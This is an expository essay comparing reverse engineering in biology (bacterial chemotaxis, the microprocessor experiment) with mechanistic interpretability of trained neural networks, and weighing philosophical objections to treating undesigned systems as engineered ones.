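# Reverse engineering in biology and in neural network interpretability

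## What reverse engineering means in biology and in AI

Reverse engineering means finding out, without design documents, how an existing system works. The term comes from industry, where a company might buy a rival's product and take it apart to learn how to build something that does the same job. Samuelson and Scotchmer (2002), in *The Law and Economics of Reverse Engineering*, define it as "the process of extracting know-how or knowledge from a human-made artifact". They say it is "reverse" because other people found the knowledge first.

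Products differ in how much they reveal about how to make them. Samuelson and Scotchmer point out that when a manufactured good is sold, much of the know-how for making it stays in the factory. A computer chip, by contrast, contains its circuit design. A program sold as machine code also contains the information a rival would want, but extracting it takes difficult analysis.

Biologists, cognitive scientists and AI researchers have since borrowed the term for things that no person designed. Evolution produced the nervous systems of animals, and the neural networks behind current AI were produced by training, an automatic process that adjusts a large set of numbers until a program performs well. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) review research that explains trained networks by the computations inside them. They note that developers need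 only design the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Evolution and training both produce working systems without a description of how they work, so many people in both fields conclude that the only way to understand such a system is to look inside it and work backward.

### From artifacts to organisms

Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Science as Reverse Engineering* (1994) gives the best-known argument for the extension. Dennett, a philosopher, describes reverse engineering as interpreting an artifact through "the design considerations that must have governed its creation". In his example, Raytheon wants to compete with a General Electric component. Its engineers buy several, run them, x-ray them, take them apart, and ask why everything they find is there, such as heavy wires or a double layer of insulation. Dennett concedes that engineers sometimes include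 pointless features or forget to remove old parts. But he argues that "optimality must be the default assumption", because an analyst who does not expect a good reason behind a feature cannot begin the analysis.

Dennett knew that natural selection sets no goals in advance, but the case for reverse engineering organisms depends on what they are, not on how they were made. If organisms and artifacts are the same sort of thing once they exist, the same backward analysis should work on both. Anyone who takes apart real machines already has to allow for historical accidents and clumsy fixes, so finding these in an animal poses no special problem for the method. Dennett even held that biology is the reverse engineering of natural systems. He did see one serious difference, which is that human engineers isolate subsystems from one another to prevent unforeseen side effects and try to give each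 a single job, while evolution has no foresight and keeps any side effect that happens to help. One part of an organism may well do several things at once as a result.

All science tries to find out how things work, but the phrase "reverse engineering" also implies that the thing studied has a function, meaning something that a system or part does that explains why it is there or what it contributes to the whole. A heart's function is to pump blood, which is why animals have one. The neuroscientist Romain Brette notes in *What is computational neuroscience?* that nobody would describe astronomy as reverse engineering the planets. Planets have mechanisms (parts and activities organised to produce a given behaviour) but no functions.

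Without the reference to function, the definition of reverse engineering is too broad. In *Reverse Engineering in Cognitive Science*, the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski quotes an influential 1990 definition from software engineering, which requires only identifying a system's components and their relations and then describing the system more abstractly. Miłkowski observes that almost any science of complex systems does this, so calling cognitive science reverse engineering in this sense is close to trivial. He finds two narrower versions more substantial. In one, researchers infer function from structure. In the other, they rebuild a capacity in a different medium, which serves as a negative test because a failed rebuild shows that their account of the capacity was missing something.

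### Down from the problem, up from the parts

A researcher can start from what a system is for and look for the machinery that does it, or start from the machinery and ask what it is for. David Marr, who studied how brains see, gave the classic framework for the first approach in *Vision* (1982). He separated three levels of explanation. The computational level states the problem the system solves and the information it has available. The algorithmic level gives a procedure that solves the problem, usually one of many possible. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

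The University of Edinburgh course notes *Marr's Levels of Analysis* illustrate the levels with a cash register. The problem is addition, and its theory consists of facts such as that adding zero changes nothing and that order does not matter. The procedure is to add the rightmost digits first and carry when a sum exceeds nine. The implementation is wires and transistors. A register made of brass gears could follow the same procedure, and a machine that counted in binary would solve the same problem with a different one.

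Marr illustrated the levels with a formula for filtering an image, a piece of retina that he believed performed roughly that operation, and a silicon chip that Graham Nudd of Hughes Research Laboratories had built to do the same. All three match at the most general level of description but share almost nothing physically. Marr thought the levels were only partly independent, because the choice of algorithm depends on both the problem and the hardware, even though the statement of the problem depends little on the hardware.

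According to Dennett, Marr thought it hopeless to build up from neurons to cell assemblies to whole brain systems, because the researcher would get lost in the details and never see the whole. Others work up from the parts anyway, and the vocabulary has become confusing as a result. *Modern Alchemy*, by Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, quotes the philosopher Carlos Zednik, who uses "reverse-engineering" as another name for the top-down strategy. Sharkey and colleagues use the term for nearly the opposite, which is breaking a network into components and then finding each component's role. They use "concept-based interpretability" for starting with a role, such as "represents the concept of a dog", and searching the network for a component that fills it.

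In practice, researchers work both top-down and bottom-up. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in the message *Re: Forward vs. Reverse Engineering* (1996), told a student puzzled by Dennett's paper that both are parts of reverse engineering, like two crews boring a tunnel from opposite sides of a mountain, though the crews do not always meet. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) argues that AI researchers should adopt the combined approach from neuroscience and study behaviour, wiring, and the activity of single neurons and whole populations side by side.

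### What a trained network is made of

A neural network consists of many simple calculators, called units or neurons, that pass numbers to one another. A typical unit multiplies each number it receives from other units by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the total. A common rule is to output the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The unit's output is called its activation. After training, activations change with each input but weights do not.

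Training sets a network's weights. Antikythera's *Learning* describes a network that learns to recognise bananas. Its trainers collect many images and label each one as banana or not banana. The weights usually start random. After each batch of images, the training program measures how wrong the network's answers were and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. By the end, the network can detect bananas even though nobody has written down what a banana looks like.

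Two comparisons have shaped how researchers think about trained networks. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah compares a trained network to a compiled program, the machine code a computer produces from what a programmer wrote. Weights correspond to the program's instructions and activations to the contents of its memory. In a rougher note that he labels speculative, *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), Olah compares training to an alien kind of evolution, and people who look inside networks to anatomists performing the first dissections.

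An analyst who reverse engineers a compiled program can recover variables that existed in its source code, where a programmer named them and had reasons for using them. A neural network never had source code, so someone who splits its activations into meaningful variables cannot assume that there is one correct way to do it.

### The three steps, and a unit that looks useless

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps, whether the object is an engine, a piece of software or a neural network. The researcher decomposes the system into simpler parts, describes what each part does and how the parts interact, and then validates the description by testing it. If a test fails, either the description or the decomposition is wrong, and the researcher revises it.

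Decomposing a network takes more than separating it into its individual units. Sharkey and colleagues report that many single units, in brains as well as in artificial networks, respond to several unrelated things. Olah describes the same difficulty in ordinary software, where the analyst has to decide which stretches of memory belong together as one variable before asking what the variable stands for.

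Researchers often use ablation, which biologists call a lesion, for description and validation. They disable a part and see what the system can no longer do. In a network, this usually means setting a unit's activation to zero or another fixed value. A network small enough to check by hand shows how ablation can mislead. It feeds one number, *x*, to two units. Unit A computes max(0, *x*), the larger of zero and *x*, and unit B computes max(0, −*x*). The output is their sum, which is the absolute value of *x*, the number with any minus sign removed.

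| Input *x* | Unit A | Unit B | Output (A + B) | Output with B removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose a tester tries only positive inputs. Every answer is still correct with unit B removed, so the tester wrongly concludes that B is useless. Recording the activations would not help, because B stays at zero for all of these inputs. The experiment is sound, but it shows only that B is unnecessary for the inputs tested.

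Even correct answers on every input would not show how the network computes them. Another network could pass *x* directly to the output and add twice the activation of unit B. It would also compute the absolute value. For example, an input of −3 would give −3 + 6 = 3. In Marr's terms, the two networks solve the same problem with different algorithms, and comparing their outputs cannot distinguish them. Ablation can, with the right input. If B is removed, an input of −3 gives 0 in the original network and −3 in the alternative. Positive inputs still give identical outputs in both.

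Reading the weights avoids this problem. The weight from the input to unit B is −1, so B must switch on for negative numbers, even if nobody has tested one. If *x* is zero or more, A gives *x* and B gives 0; if *x* is negative, A gives 0 and B gives −*x*. These two cases cover every possible input. Olah is hopeful about large networks for the same reason. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of values in each input, so nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of them, but the weights are a finite description of what the network does with all of them. It is a separate question whether people can understand that description when it has billions of entries rather than the few needed for two units.

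### Kinds of access

What a researcher can find out depends a good deal on what they can see and change, and "access" covers several different things.

The wiring is one of them. A chip's netlist is a complete list of its transistors or logic gates and the wires joining them. An animal's connectome is a complete map of its neurons and their connections, which Jain and Lichtman (2026) call "the foundational blueprint of brain function". But Olah stresses in another note, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), that a connectome alone does not show whether a given connection excites or inhibits the next neuron, or how strongly, whereas anyone can read the weights of an artificial network. On a wiring diagram of the absolute-value network, units A and B look the same, with one line in and one line out, and only their weights distinguish them.

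Researchers can record activity more completely in an artificial neural network than in a brain. Neuroscientists' recordings are noisy and cover a limited number of neurons and stimuli. Olah notes that researchers routinely record every unit in a network as it processes millions of images, and can return to the same units later and find them unchanged. To intervene in a brain, neuroscientists can use light to silence chosen neurons or make them fire, a technique called optogenetics. In a network, a researcher can set any unit to any value or edit a single weight without changing the others.

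Researchers can also copy a neural network exactly, so people who work on the same network can all examine the same unit and check one another's claims about it. Each laboratory animal has its own neurons, and scientists who find an interesting one soon lose it because the probe comes out or the animal dies. Developers can save copies of a network as it trains, which can help researchers understand it by showing how it formed. Olah likens studying such a series to developmental anatomy. Biologists have fossils and living relatives to study, but no saved copies of nervous systems from earlier stages of evolution.

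Reverse engineers by definition work without design documents. Where someone else holds these documents, as a chip's manufacturer may, they can provide ground truth, an independently known correct account against which to check a method. For a trained network, the documents cover only the arrangement of the units and the training procedure.

Full access to a neural network means being able to read and change any weight or activation, and to copy and rerun the network freely. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that networks were inscrutable black boxes. Sharkey and colleagues now describe a level of access and control over artificial minds that is "simply not possible in biological systems".

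One question is whether reverse engineering is a sound approach to things that nobody designed. Dennett thought it was, while Guest and colleagues deny that any true form of it can make sense of them. Another is whether a researcher who could read and alter everything in a system might still miss how it works. Neuroscientists had nearly that much access when they tried their methods on a simulated microprocessor.

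## How bacteria adapt, and whether undesigned things can be reverse engineered

Whether reverse engineering suits things that nobody designed is hard to settle in the abstract, but the method has worked on bacteria. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims towards food and other useful chemicals, a behaviour called chemotaxis. In the late 1990s, researchers explained how it stays sensitive to small changes in its surroundings, then tested the explanation in living cells.

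### How *E. coli* finds its way

An *E. coli* cell swims in one direction for about a second, tumbles for about a tenth of a second, and then swims in a new random direction. It is too small to compare the concentration of a chemical at its two ends, so it compares concentrations over time, as the course chapter *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway* explains. If an attractant such as the amino acid aspartate becomes more concentrated as the cell swims, the cell tumbles less often, so it spends longer swimming toward the attractant than away from it.

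For this to work, the cell has to adapt to whatever level of attractant surrounds it. Otherwise a cell in rich surroundings would almost never tumble, and a further rise in attractant could hardly reduce its tumbling. When attractant rises and then stays constant, tumbling drops at once, then returns to its earlier frequency over several minutes. Biologists call this "exact adaptation". It lets *E. coli* follow gradients at background concentrations spanning five orders of magnitude.

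A few proteins control how often the cell tumbles. Receptors span the cell's membrane, and each one, together with two partner proteins, switches between an active and an inactive state. Active receptors attach phosphate groups to a messenger protein, CheY, which interacts with the cell's motors and makes the cell tumble. When attractant binds to a receptor, the active state becomes less likely, so the cell quickly starts to tumble less.

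A slower process works in the opposite direction. An enzyme called CheR adds small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, which makes the active state more likely. A second enzyme, CheB, removes the tags. After a rise in attractant, the receptors gain methyl groups until their activity has recovered.

Biologists knew these parts and their interactions in some detail by the mid-1990s, but that knowledge did not explain why the recovery was exact. The added methyl groups must exactly offset the attractant's effect at every concentration.

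### Why activity returns to the same level

Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed an explanation that rests on two main assumptions. CheR works at full speed all the time, so it adds methyl groups at a constant rate. CheB removes methyl groups only from active receptors, so the rate of removal depends on how many receptors are active. In simplified form, with *m* for the amount of methylation and *A* for the receptors' activity:

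*dm/dt* = *r* − *b·A*

The left side is the rate at which methylation changes. On the right, *r* is the rate at which CheR adds methyl groups, and *b* sets how fast CheB removes them at a given level of activity.

Methylation stops changing when the two rates are equal, *r* = *b·A*, so activity settles at *A* = *r/b* whatever the concentration of attractant. With *r* = 1 and *b* = 2, activity settles at 0.5. If activity drops to 0.25, methylation grows at a rate of 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, which pushes activity back up. If activity rises to 0.75, methylation shrinks at the same rate and activity comes down.

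To follow a whole episode, we also need a rule for how attractant and methylation together set the activity. Suppose, purely for illustration, that *A* = *m*/(1 + *L*), where *L* is the level of attractant. In each row below, a cell that has adapted to *L* = 0, where *m* = 0.5, is exposed to a new level.

| New attractant level *L* | Activity just after the change | Methylation after adaptation | Activity after adaptation |
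|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.5 |

The result depends on CheB's preference for active receptors. If CheB removed methyl groups from all receptors alike, the equation would be *dm/dt* = *r* − *b·m*. Methylation would then settle at 0.5 at any attractant level, and a cell at *L* = 9 would stay at an activity of 0.05. Letting *r* rise with the attractant could restore exact adaptation, but only if *r* equaled exactly 1 + *L*. Earlier models of chemotaxis relied on similar fine tuning, and could reproduce exact adaptation only if the reaction rates had just the right values.

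The straight-line term *b·A* is an approximation that holds when activity is low. In Barkai and Leibler's equation, CheB has a maximum rate *V*, and the rate of removal is *V·A*/(*K* + *A*), where *K* is the activity at which CheB works at half its maximum rate. Activity then settles at *K·r*/(*V* − *r*), which again does not depend on the attractant. With *r* = 1, *V* = 3 and *K* = 1, this is again 0.5. The only new condition is that *r* must be smaller than *V*, because otherwise CheB could not remove methyl groups as fast as CheR adds them.

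Their full model had receptors with several methylation sites, so they simulated it on a computer. They started with one set of reaction rates and protein amounts and altered all the values at random, more than 6,000 times. When they changed every value by a factor of two, over 80 per cent of the altered systems still came within 15 per cent of exact adaptation. They could also change most reaction rates by several orders of magnitude, one at a time, with little effect on how exactly the system adapted. But the time it took to adapt and the activity it returned to varied widely. In the simplified equation, raising *r* from 1 to 1.5 moves the resting activity from 0.5 to 0.75, but the cell still returns to 0.75 at every level of attractant.

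Biologists could test the model by changing the amount of an enzyme in a living cell. Under the model, this should change how fast the cell adapts and how often it tumbles at rest, but not how exactly it adapts. If exact adaptation depended on fine tuning, it should be lost too.

### Changing the enzymes in living cells

Uri Alon and colleagues, including Barkai and Leibler, did the experiment in 1999. They took bacteria that lacked the gene for CheR and gave them a copy that the experimenters could turn up or down with a chemical called IPTG. Then they filmed the cells, added a large dose of aspartate, and counted tumbles until their frequency levelled off.

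Cells without any CheR did not tumble and could not adapt. This lesion experiment shows that adaptation needs the enzyme, but not whether it needs a particular amount, so the graded changes in the amount of CheR mattered more. *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway* gives readings taken from the published graphs, and the table below includes some of these readings. Precision is the resting tumbling frequency of cells without added aspartate divided by that of cells that have adapted to it, so 1 means exact adaptation.

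| CheR (normal amount = 1) | Time to adapt (minutes) | Resting tumbles per second | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 22 | 0.19 | 1.13 |
| 0.8 | 13 | 0.35 | 1.16 |
| 1.2 | 9 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| 3.3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 5.7 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.98 |

The adaptation time changed more than twentyfold and the tumbling frequency more than threefold, but precision stayed around 1, within experimental error. The team varied the amount of CheR about a hundredfold, up to about 50 times the normal amount, and adaptation stayed exact throughout. It also stayed exact when they changed the amounts of other proteins in the network, including CheB.

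Alon's team also showed that bacteria can adapt exactly without a feedback loop that many biologists had thought was responsible. In this loop, active receptors put phosphate on CheB as well as on the messenger CheY, and the phosphate makes CheB remove methyl groups faster. On a diagram of the network, it looks like the loop an engineer would draw to hold activity steady. But when the team replaced CheB with a version that lacks the region where the phosphate attaches, the cells still adapted exactly. The feedback that Barkai and Leibler had proposed is much harder to notice, because it consists only of CheB acting on some receptors and not others.

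### An engineer's name for it

A year later, *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2000) showed that the model contains integral feedback, a standard device from control engineering. If a car's cruise control opened the throttle only in proportion to the current shortfall in speed, the car would settle slightly below the set speed when climbing a hill, because with no shortfall there would be no extra throttle. An integral controller adds up the shortfall over time and keeps opening the throttle until the car is back at the set speed.

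The bacterium's equation has the same form once it is rearranged:

*dm/dt* = −*b* × (*A* − *r/b*)

The term in brackets is the error, which is the gap between the current activity and the level it returns to. Methylation at any moment is therefore its starting value minus *b* times the total error accumulated since the start. Methylation can stop changing only when the error is zero.

Yi and colleagues also argued that a system needs some form of integral control to adapt perfectly and robustly. A biologist who finds another cell that adapts exactly, despite large changes in its proteins, therefore has reason to look for something that accumulates error before knowing which molecules are involved, and they may well differ from those in *E. coli*. *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis* describes a model of another bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*, whose network has two extra feedback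 loops. The model also predicts robust adaptation, but this is weak evidence because its builders took robustness into account when they developed it. It also predicts that the resting level of the tumbling signal, which is sensitive to CheR and CheB in *E. coli*, is insensitive to them in *B. subtilis*.

Adaptation in real cells has limits. In *E. coli* with only the aspartate receptor, later measurements showed some loss of precision with as little as 10 micromolar of an attractant similar to aspartate. One possible cause is a limit on methylation. In the illustration above, if a receptor had room for only 4 units of methylation, a cell at *L* = 9 could not reach the 5 it needs, and its activity would settle at 0.4. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* (2023) raises the possibility that perfect adaptation is very rare and that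 near-perfect adaptation is good enough for a cell. The argument that integral control is necessary applies fully only to perfect adaptation.

### The case for treating networks like organisms

Dennett could fairly claim chemotaxis as support, because the research relied heavily on an engineer's question. Barkai and Leibler asked how the mechanism could keep working when its parts vary. They noted that genetically identical bacteria differ considerably in adaptation time and resting tumbling frequency, yet all of them adapt. This is easy to understand if exact adaptation is robust, but puzzling if it depends on fine tuning. So they had grounds to prefer a robust mechanism before anyone ran the decisive test. But their reasoning required only the assumption that adaptation was useful to the cell, not Dennett's default assumption that the design was optimal.

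Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that AI researchers should approach trained networks in the same way, investigating them as they would an organism once they become complex enough. Much research on explaining AI deals with one decision at a time, for instance by marking the parts of an image that most affected the answer. Kästner and Crook think this misses how the system works as a whole. Their example is CLIP, a network that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Marking the label as important would not explain why CLIP relied on it. But researchers who looked inside found neurons that respond both to images and to text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

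The methods that Kästner and Crook recommend are the ones biologists use, and they include rebuilding a capacity from its parts to check the account. An obvious retort is that biologists still do not understand the brain, so biology is a poor model to copy. Kästner and Crook answer that AI researchers start from a better position, because they have full access to the network, know its training data and objective, and can choose to build future systems that are easier to study. (For a commercial model with secret weights, all of this is true only of the developer.)

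Better access makes it easier to answer questions about function, but those may be the wrong questions to ask about something nobody designed. Several critics of reverse engineering think they often are.

### Useful parts and accidental ones

In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked the habit of treating every trait as an adaptation. Their main example comes from St Mark's Basilica in Venice. When builders rest a dome on rounded arches, tapering triangular spaces called spandrels appear between the arches. The spaces are a by-product of the arches, but artists filled the ones in St Mark's with mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might think the architect had made the spaces to hold them. Gould and Lewontin thought biologists often made the same mistake, splitting an organism into traits, thinking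 up a use for each, and replacing any story that failed with another, without asking whether the trait was simply a by-product.

The objection partly applies even to chemotaxis. CheB might act only on active receptors because of an accident in how the two molecules fit together. Robust adaptation would then follow automatically, and natural selection need never have favoured robustness itself. Alon's team found it tempting to conclude that selection had made the most important properties robust, but their evidence was only about importance. Bacteria that lack both CheR and CheB adapt only partly, and they are very bad at climbing gradients even though their resting tumbling frequency is close to normal. Bacteria with an abnormal tumbling frequency but normal adaptation climb about as well as ordinary ones. These comparisons are good evidence that exact adaptation helps the cell to navigate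 now, but they don't show how it arose.

In *Design sans adaptation* (2015), Sara Green, Arnon Levy and William Bechtel use this distinction to give a general reply. They argue that biologists who look for design principles are often asking how existing organisms manage to do what they do. These biologists can use an engineer's tools, including calculations of what would be optimal, without claiming that selection produced a trait for the job it does. Integral feedback is a good example, because the proof that it brings activity back to *r/b* is the same whether selection favoured it or it came along with something else.

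de Lorenzo (2018), in *Evolutionary tinkering vs. rational engineering in the times of synthetic biology*, takes a similar line and coins the word "technonomy" for the appearance of design without a designer. He also questions whether evolution's habit of reusing old parts really separates it from engineering. Feathers first kept dinosaurs warm and later helped birds to fly. But the glue on Post-it notes began as a failed adhesive that was too weak for its intended job, and a mechanism for loading bombs onto aircraft found a second use in swapping the batteries of electric cars.

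This reply works, but Green, Levy and Bechtel defend only the search for what a part contributes to the whole. Anyone who relies on their defence has to give up claims about why the part is there, unless historical evidence supports those claims.

The same gap exists in trained networks, even though their developers wrote down the training objective. The banana-recognising network was trained to reduce its error on labelled images, but that error is measured on the output of the whole network, not on each unit. A unit that responds to yellow might be essential for recognising bananas, or it might be left over from the random starting weights and make no difference to the answer. Gould and Lewontin's warning therefore applies to networks too, but it is easier to act on because researchers can remove the unit, measure the error again over many images, and look through saved copies of the network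 to see when the response appeared. Biologists have no such record of how CheB came to prefer active receptors.

### What a cell can sense and what an engineer can see

In *What is computational neuroscience?*, Brette objects to assumptions behind the comparison with engineering. One objection comes from the biologist Humberto Maturana. We understand a machine by relating its structure to its function. Besides a structure, a living thing has what Maturana called an organisation, a set of processes that produce the structure and that the structure sustains. The structure can change while the organism stays the same. Brette points out that the wiring between neurons changes a great deal over a life, and even within an hour.

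Chemotaxis shows that an explanation can account for some change of this kind. The methylation of the receptors keeps shifting, and the explanation describes the balance of rates that makes it shift. But it takes the enzymes CheR and CheB as given. It doesn't cover how the cell makes and replaces them while also feeding itself and dividing, which is closer to what Maturana had in mind.

This objection is much weaker for a trained network, which does not have to maintain or rebuild itself to keep working. Its weights stay fixed unless someone trains it further, so a correct description of its structure stays correct.

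Brette also argues that a biological plan has to be one that the growing cells themselves can follow. An engineer stands outside the machine and can specify the coordinates of each part, but a growing nerve fibre can respond only to what it touches and senses. Its plan therefore has to consist of ways of getting somewhere, not a list of positions. Saying that certain neurons connect to the back of the brain describes the result from outside, so it cannot be the instruction that the neurons follow.

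This is a sound constraint on explanations, and Barkai and Leibler's satisfies it. CheR works at a steady rate and CheB acts on the active receptors it meets, so activity ends up at *r/b*. No molecule stores this value or compares the activity with it, although it looks like a set point in the equation.

People who study networks need the same discipline. Someone who calls a unit a banana detector is drawing on their own knowledge of bananas, whereas the network received only grids of numbers and labels. The unit may respond to a pattern that we have no word for. Kästner and Crook consider a similar worry, that researchers may lack the concepts to describe what a network has learned. They reply that scientists regularly invent concepts when the existing ones fail, and that nothing so far suggests that networks contain structure too alien for people to grasp. Biologists' record is encouraging,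 although it does not guarantee that every network will be as tractable.

### Porcelain and computers

Guest and colleagues object that "reverse engineering" covers two tasks that require different reasoning. One is copying a substance, and their example is porcelain. Chinese potters had made it for centuries when Europeans began buying it in large quantities and trying to work out the recipe. A workshop in Florence produced a soft version in about 1575. The alchemist Johann Böttger made true porcelain in Saxony in 1708, and a few years later the Jesuit missionary François Xavier d'Entrecolles sent letters home from China describing the process. In 1794 Josiah Spode developed a third kind in England, bone china, which contains ash from cattle bones.

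Guest and colleagues formally describe the hunt for porcelain as a search. Given a set of possible ingredients, a class of possible methods and a target substance, the task is to find ingredients and a method that together produce something with all the target's relevant properties. For porcelain, the search succeeds if the result is as white, hard and translucent as the target.

The other job is to copy a computer, as engineers in the Soviet Union and its allies did with IBM's System/360. Physically different machines can carry out the same computation, as Marr's cash registers did, so the engineers need to reproduce the computation, and their copy can differ physically from the original. Guest and colleagues complain that many scientists who say the brain is a kind of computer reason as though it were a kind of porcelain. These scientists find that an artificial network's activity correlates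 with a brain's, or that the two have a similar structure, and infer that they work in the same way. The paper's last and boldest claim is that neither kind of reverse engineering can make sense of things that nobody engineered.

Part of this last claim depends on the definition. Guest and colleagues start from Samuelson and Scotchmer's account, which restricts reverse engineering to human-made artifacts and so excludes bacteria. Their more substantial objection is to the belief that understanding something means being able to make it. They accept that a scientist could explain the mind as a computing system without rebuilding it. The chemotaxis researchers likewise made no artificial bacterium. They convinced people with a prediction about what would happen to living cells when the amount of an enzyme changed. Even if this does not count as reverse engineering in the strict sense, they successfully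 worked backward from a behaviour to a mechanism.

The same case supports their warning about resemblance. A fine-tuned model and Barkai and Leibler's model both reproduce the adaptation of a normal cell, so matching normal behaviour could not have shown which was right. Researchers had to change the amount of CheR a hundredfold to find out.

Trained networks raise the same problem. A network is a computation running on a computer, so the second kind of reverse engineering suits it better than it suits a brain, even though nobody engineered the values of its weights. But two networks with similar outputs may use different methods, as the two that computed an absolute value did, and similar activations do not establish that the methods are the same.

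### Systems without clean parts

In *Artifacts and levels of abstraction*, the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2022) raises the objection with the most bearing on AI. She argues that comparing brains with machines appeals to scientists because it seems to let them ignore most of the detail. A programmer can write in a high-level language such as Python without knowing the machine code underneath, because computer designers deliberately separated the two. If the brain also had levels and self-contained modules, researchers could treat each module as a black box and study only its inputs and outputs. Chirimuuta doubts that evolution produces brains organized this way.

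Herbert Simon made the classic argument that evolution must build complex organisms out of relatively independent parts. He told a story of two watchmakers to show that a complex watch is far more likely to get finished if its maker first puts together stable sub-assemblies, and he reasoned that the same is true of organisms. Chirimuuta replies that evolution patches what already exists and puts old parts to new uses, so parts end up connected in all directions and, as Dennett expected, doing several jobs. She cites findings that everything seems to interact with everything else in the signalling networks of cells. In a brain, unlike a computer, it is also hard to say which processes handle information and which merely keep the tissue alive.

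Chemotaxis provides some evidence for both sides. Barkai and Leibler treated the network as a module, leaving out the differences between receptor types, any interaction between receptors, and the network's links to the rest of the cell. Their prediction still succeeded. They suggested that because a robust property does not depend on the exact values of the network's parameters, it should not depend much on disturbances from elsewhere in the cell either. That would let biologists find some principles of how cells work without a complete molecular description. But it also means that the method works best on robust properties. The same simplified model would be a poor guide to the exact adaptation time of a particular cell. The phosphate loop on CheB also shows that someone thinking like an engineer can pick out the wrong part of a real network.

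de Lorenzo offers evidence that points both ways. The genomes of bacteria that live inside other organisms have shrunk to a minimum, and they show a good deal of modularity in the essential functions. Yet although a living cell needs an estimated 300 to 500 functions, a search across microbial genomes for genes common to all of them found none. Evolution has kept the functions and repeatedly changed the parts that perform them, so knowing what a cell must do says little about which genes do it.

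Dennett's fallback for messy cases was to start from what a good design would look like and then note where the organism departs from it. Chirimuuta thinks that in biology this first guess may usually be too far off to help. Researchers can only find out how often that is true by checking case by case. Chemotaxis is a favourable case because it involves a few kinds of protein and an output that researchers can count under a microscope, so it would be rash to expect the approach to work as well on a brain.

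Chirimuuta sees a further difficulty with trained networks. Machines were useful models for organisms because people understood machines. Networks that organise themselves through training may resemble organisms more closely, but they are harder to understand than older machines, so comparing a brain with one may not explain the brain. She recalls the mathematician John von Neumann's prediction that the builders of automata would one day be as helpless before their creations as scientists are before complex natural phenomena.

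The missing-modules objection does carry over, perhaps more fully than any of the others, because nothing in the usual training objective rewards a network for giving each unit a single job. Kästner and Crook grant that a network's functional parts may not line up with its units or layers, but they think that decomposability is a matter of degree and that researchers can look for parts spread across many units. They are less worried about size. Nobody could inspect the 175 billion weights and similar parameters of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, one at a time, but a pattern that involves many weights and recurs in many places can greatly reduce what there is to explain. They say that how far a particular network can be decomposed in this way is an empirical question that researchers can answer only by trying.

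## Neuroscience methods tested on a microprocessor

The biologists who explained chemotaxis had to understand only a few kinds of protein. Yuri Lazebnik of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory studied a messier process, how cells kill themselves. Researchers were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on it. He noticed that the more facts they collected, the less anyone seemed to understand. A mathematics teacher had advised him to test a method on a problem with a known answer, so in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002) he imagined his colleagues trying to repair a broken transistor radio with the methods they used on cells.

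The radio has about a hundred parts. The biologists buy a large supply of identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. A lucky researcher finds that removing one wire stops the music. The wire leads to a long metal rod, which becomes known as the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory then finds that some radios need a graphite object instead, and names it the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until somebody discovers a switch that controls whether the radio uses the rod or the graphite object. Anyone who knows radios would recognise the rod and the graphite object as aerials, and the switch as the one that changes the waveband.

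The biologists eventually catalogue every part and connection. They can replace a burnt-out part because it looks different from the same part in a working radio, but they cannot repair a radio whose adjustable parts are set wrongly, because a wrong setting does not change how a part looks or what it connects to. Lazebnik thought an engineer would succeed because engineers describe circuits in a standard, quantitative language, and he urged biologists to develop one.

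Lazebnik's experiment was imaginary, but Eric Jonas of the University of California, Berkeley, and Konrad Kording of Northwestern University carried out a real one on something more complicated than a radio. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they applied standard neuroscience methods to the chip from an early games console. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes the problem that led them to do this. Neuroscientists need the right data to test their analysis methods, but they can't tell whether the data are worth collecting until they have tested the methods. Using a chip avoids this problem because people already know how it works.

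### A chip in place of an animal

The chip was the MOS 6502, which a small team designed in the 1970s. It ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical version ran Atari's console. A group called Visual6502 had reconstructed its wiring from a physical chip. They dissolved the packaging in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and joined 72 images into one picture of 342 megapixels. They traced the wires and transistors in the picture, partly by hand and partly with software, and produced a netlist with 3,510 transistors. Another 1,018 transistors, which hold wires at a high voltage by default, were in a layer the group could not photograph, so they inferred them from the rest of the circuit.

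A transistor is an electrically controlled switch, and all 3,510 in the chip respond to their inputs in the same known way. The netlist was therefore enough to build a simulator that calculates the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor from moment to moment. The simulator is accurate enough to run the original games, and it produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. It gave Jonas and Kording the same kind of full access to the chip that researchers can have to a trained network.

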